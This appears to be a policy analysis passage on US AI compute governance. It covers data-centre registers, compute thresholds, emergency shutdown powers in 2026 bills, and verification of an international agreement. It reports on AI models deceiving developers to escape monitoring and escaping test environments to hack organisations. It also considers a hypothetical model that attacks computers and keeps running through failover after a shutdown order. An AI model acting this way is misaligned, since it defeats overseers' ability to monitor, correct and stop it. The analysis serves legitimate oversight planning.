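They also warn about leaks of commercial secrets, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. They propose guardrails such as privacy-preserving technology, regular reviews of which chips to control, and procedural safeguards for companies. These concerns are smallest for a register of a few hundred industrial sites and largest for software that monitors what every chip is doing. The case for compute governance is therefore strongest for roughly what designation would cover, which is large sites and basic facts about them.

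### What a critical-infrastructure regime could supply

Designation's most useful contribution would be a register of sites and owners. ARI lists asset mapping among the things AI lacks because it has no sector of its own. For compute governance, each entry would need the site's location, the owners of the building and the chips, the main users, the number and type of chips, and any fast links to other sites. The entry for Fairwater Atlanta would name at least three companies.

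The July FRONTIER text would create a different register. A large developer would have to file its names, its main address, all its US offices, its significant owners and three contacts, but not its data centres. A developer that rents all its computing could therefore register fully without telling the government where any of its models are.

The bill would also miss some owners. A developer counts as "large" only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A well-funded laboratory that hadn't yet sold anything could spend $23 billion on Site T, the training campus, without having to register, although it would still have to report incidents. The cloud company behind Site I wouldn't count as a developer if it only ran other companies' models. An infrastructure register would include both owners if it covered owner-occupied sites.

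Incident reports would overlap. Under the FRONTIER text, a developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about the theft of weights, a loss of control over a model, or a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring. CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting law, has the same deadline, but its reports go to CISA and cover only cyber incidents. One theft at Site T could therefore require reports to two departments within 72 hours. If a model deceived its developer without breaking into any system, the developer would probably report it only to Commerce.

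CIRCIA also creates a legal barrier between the two purposes. It generally bars governments from using information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate that company, because Congress wanted companies to report freely. The rule is sensible for ransomware, but a safety regulator couldn't simply take over CISA's reports and act on them. Congress would have to lift the restriction for AI, which would make companies somewhat less candid, or give the regulator its own reporting channel.

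Inspections would need a separate law in the United States. An inspector at Site T could count racks, compare them with the register, and check who has access to the weights. Electricity meter readings might also help, since power demand swings more during training than during inference. The readings would be enough to show that a site registered for inference was probably training a model, but not which model.

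Vetted staff would matter for safety as well as security. A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a problem needs people at the site whom both sides trust with secrets, and background checks take months. If the checks had already been completed under designation, investigators could start sooner.

It's less clear that designation would supply the right lead agency. CISA is the usual candidate for an AI sector, but all three of the main bills would put the safety regulator in the Commerce Department. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", which leaves CISA out, is supposed to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies and infrastructure organisations. A developer could have to deal with one agency on protecting its sites, another on testing its models,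 and a task force on both.

### What it would leave out

None of this reveals what Site T is training. The register would show a campus with about 725,000 H100-equivalents running at full power, but the chips, guards and electricity bill would look the same whether the model was a better coding assistant or one that could help design a biological weapon.

A right to enter the data centre is neither necessary nor enough to test a model. Testers can work from an office, but they need proper access to the model. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave testing to independent organisations.

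Limits on capability are even further from infrastructure law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft would let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Computing power is an obvious input, and to enforce a limit on it, the centre would need to know how many chips each developer was using, including rented ones. Without the site register, the centre would depend on the developer's own figures.

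A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a plan that includes proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, according to the text on congress.wiki. Such monitoring would go well beyond a register, and the privacy and secrecy objections are most serious for measures like this.

### The reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup>

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above a certain size to report its existence, location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes his administration's approach as a sharp departure, aimed at winning a race with China and removing obstacles to innovation.

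The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the order covered clusters of about

10<sup>20</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 50,000 H100s

Epoch AI puts Fairwater Wisconsin's current peak at 8.82 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, nearly nine times the threshold. It expects the peak to reach 8.96 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 2028, about 90 times the threshold.

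This calculation depends on numerical precision, which the order didn't specify. At 16 bits, an H100 is half as fast as at 8 bits, so the threshold would be 100,000 chips and Wisconsin would exceed it by a factor of about 4.4. At 4 bits, which newer chips handle at roughly twice their 8-bit speed, the factor would be about 18. A new rule would have to specify one precision, or owners would choose the one that suited them.

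A fixed threshold meant for the largest sites would also gradually cover fairly ordinary data centres. At Wisconsin's present density, 50,000 H100-equivalents need about 41 MW for the computing equipment and cost about $1.6 billion. At the density Epoch projects for 2028, the same capacity would need 25 MW and cost less than $1 billion. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a threshold equal to today's record would be an eighth of the new record after 21 months.

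That would matter less for a reporting duty than for an expensive security duty. Epoch estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, enough to fill at most 320 clusters of this size. An agency could easily keep a list that long. If the total tripled again in 2026, the maximum would be 960 clusters, which would still be manageable to register but a lot to inspect.

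Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs, so one that required a huge cluster in 2023 may now require a small one. As clusters also grow, the same threshold can become too low to single out the largest sites and too high to flag dangerous capabilities. Officials can solve the first problem by tying the threshold to the market, for example by covering any site with at least a tenth of the largest site's capacity. That would make the second problem worse, since the threshold would rise while dangerous models needed less computing power to train.

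The FRONTIER text covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets officials raise that threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If someone found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

A model threshold and a cluster threshold also measure different things. If chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, a cluster right at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes 29 days to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Site T could do it in two. A cluster rule lets officials identify who could soon train a frontier model, whereas a model rule applies once training has started, which at Site T might be only two days before it finishes.

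Training across several sites blurs the cluster threshold further. The 2023 order covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. If a company built three halls in different states, each with 40,000 H100-equivalents, it would have 120,000 in total, well over the threshold, but none of the halls would have to report. Lowering the network speed in the definition wouldn't help much, because Google DeepMind's newer training method needs only 2 to 5 gigabits a second between sites. A better rule would add up all the computing that one company owns or rents, and list the individual sites underneath. Epoch already does something like this when it groups the Wisconsin site under a wider project called Microsoft AI WAN.

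### Keeping a site running and stopping a model

Infrastructure law mostly exists to keep things running, but safety oversight may need to stop them. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI centre responded with voluntary guidance, asking companies to write "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart.

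Continuity plans that keep a cluster's services running can also make it harder to shut down a dangerous model. Suppose officials order Site I to stop running a model that has begun attacking other computers. The site's failover software can't distinguish an ordered shutdown from a power cut, so it might send the requests to another site, load the same weights there and start the model again. Better continuity plans include more backup sites, all of which a shutdown has to reach. An operator would need a separate command that stops the model everywhere and prevents it from restarting.

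A hacker who gained control of that command could also switch off the hospitals' service without touching a generator. The command should require approval from more than one person and leave a record that nobody can erase, though these safeguards would make it slower to use in a real emergency.

Site T would be easier to stop than Site I. A week's pause at Site T would cost its owner around $88 million in idle equipment, or about $12.6 million a day, but it wouldn't affect patients. Stopping Site I would affect people who had nothing to do with the danger. At Site M, the mixed campus, officials could stop the training and keep the hospital service running, as long as the two didn't share the dangerous model.

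Shutting down a model is usually different from shutting down a site, so emergency orders under the FRONTIER text would apply to a developer and a named model. The commerce secretary could restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. An order could therefore cut off the public while leaving hospitals connected, or Site I could switch to an older model. The order would also apply to versions that the developer had fine-tuned, and to anyone who knew about the order and helped the developer get round it, probably including a cloud company.

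The nuclear industry shows that one sector can have both kinds of oversight. Nuclear reactors belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the Department of Homeland Security leads the government's work with that sector. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses the plants and can close them. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Designation does not protect a plant from such an order. The arrangement works partly because other power plants can take over. Similarly, an AI regulator will find it much easier to stop a model if hospitals that use it have an alternative. Continuity rules for Site I would therefore make a shutdown safer, although they would also make it technically harder.

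### The powers in the 2026 proposals

| Law or proposal | Who would decide | What they could order |
|---|---|---|
| Grid emergency powers, in force | Energy secretary, after the president declares an emergency | Steps to protect or restore critical electricity equipment |
| Nuclear licensing, in force | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The shutdown of a reactor |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | A halt to, or limits on, a model's development, release or internal use |
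| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce secretary and the department's AI centre | Emergency halts, blocked releases, and limits on growth in capabilities or inputs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | The slowdown or shutdown of an AI system |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing binding |

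Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan co-led the original FRONTIER Act, but the bill has changed since July, and Trahan now has a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. The SAFE draft is the strongest in their view and the only one with support from both parties, though just one Republican supports it.

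Timing is a weakness of the SAFE draft. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Epoch expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have ten times its present computing capacity by then.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is the bill that comes closest to infrastructure law. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If the president also made CISA the lead agency for an AI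 sector, the Department of Homeland Security would be responsible both for keeping AI services running and for switching them off. That could improve decisions, since one official would see both the harm from shutting a system down and the harm from leaving it running. It could also delay a shutdown, because a department that helps companies avoid outages every day may be reluctant to cause one.

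Officials would also need to know when to act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, criticizes the SAFE outline and California's similar recommendations for not defining an emergency. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the trigger as a "serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER text is more precise, requiring a present or impending risk of a single incident in which AI kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, by helping to make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

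That definition is nearly the reverse of the 2001 law's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on what would happen if a system stopped. FRONTIER's depends on what would happen if it carried on, and neither definition covers both. In an emergency order, the commerce secretary would have to explain the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, but would not have to identify who would lose the service. A register of the hospitals and utilities that depend on each model would supply that information, and infrastructure officials are the obvious people to compile it.

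The proposals contain less about protecting data centres. The FRONTIER text requires large developers to publish how they secure unpublished weights against theft and tampering, but its framework requirements don't mention guards, background checks or power supplies. Under the SAFE draft, the government presence would be evaluators to test models, not officers to protect a campus. Bureau of AI states that the revised FRONTIER Act reportedly guarantees independent testers "embedded access" to developers. Testers with that much access would themselves be a security risk, and the July text lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and take nothing away.

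The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters lists six companies that agreed to this: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle aren't among them, although they own much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. The auditors may learn much about how the developers work, but the accord is a weak basis for overseeing the computing sites.

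### Checking an international agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Each would need to find the other's large clusters, count the chips and check what the chips were being used for. A register that each side could inspect would help a lot with the first two. If the declared sites accounted for nearly all the chips that manufacturers had shipped, few would be left for a secret site. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry for this reason.

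The register would also have to include inference sites. Chips that serve customers during the day can train a model at night, so an agreement that covered only training campuses would leave out much of the capacity a violator could use.

Checking use is much harder. An appendix to the 2024 paper compares computing power with uranium, which is helpful up to a point because both are physical and hard to produce. But nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment from a uranium sample, whereas a chip looks the same whether it spent last month training a banned model or recommending products. Because Site T can do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days, even weekly visits could miss a prohibited run. Inspectors would need records or instruments that covered the time between visits.

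Sastry and colleagues suggest two approaches. Privacy-preserving monitoring would let a site show what kind of work its chips had done without revealing the data or the model weights. Multiparty control would prevent a risky training run from starting unless several parties approved it. They caution that some ideas in this field still need basic research, so a government shouldn't sign an agreement on the assumption that either approach is ready.

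The security measures that come with designation could hinder inspections by rival states. Done properly, designation would give Site T vetted staff, tight limits on outgoing data and secrecy about its layout. These measures are meant to keep out foreign intelligence services, but they would also exclude a rival state's inspectors. Too much secrecy could also make sabotage deterrence more dangerous, since a rival that can't see into a site may assume the worst.

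Arms control has dealt with similar problems. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data about their nuclear forces but published only totals, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Governments could share a register of AI sites in the same way, without publishing a list of targets for drone attacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", in which the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems before inspectors enter. That works at a chemical plant, but inspectors at an AI cluster would need to check the computers themselves.

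The best time to resolve this is before construction. An owner could put electricity meters, network monitors and sealed chip counters in a separate area, where foreign inspectors could read them without getting near the model weights. Adding them later would mean interrupting the site's operations and letting outsiders study its wiring. A government that imposes security conditions on a new campus could also require space for this equipment, even if no inspection agreement exists yet.
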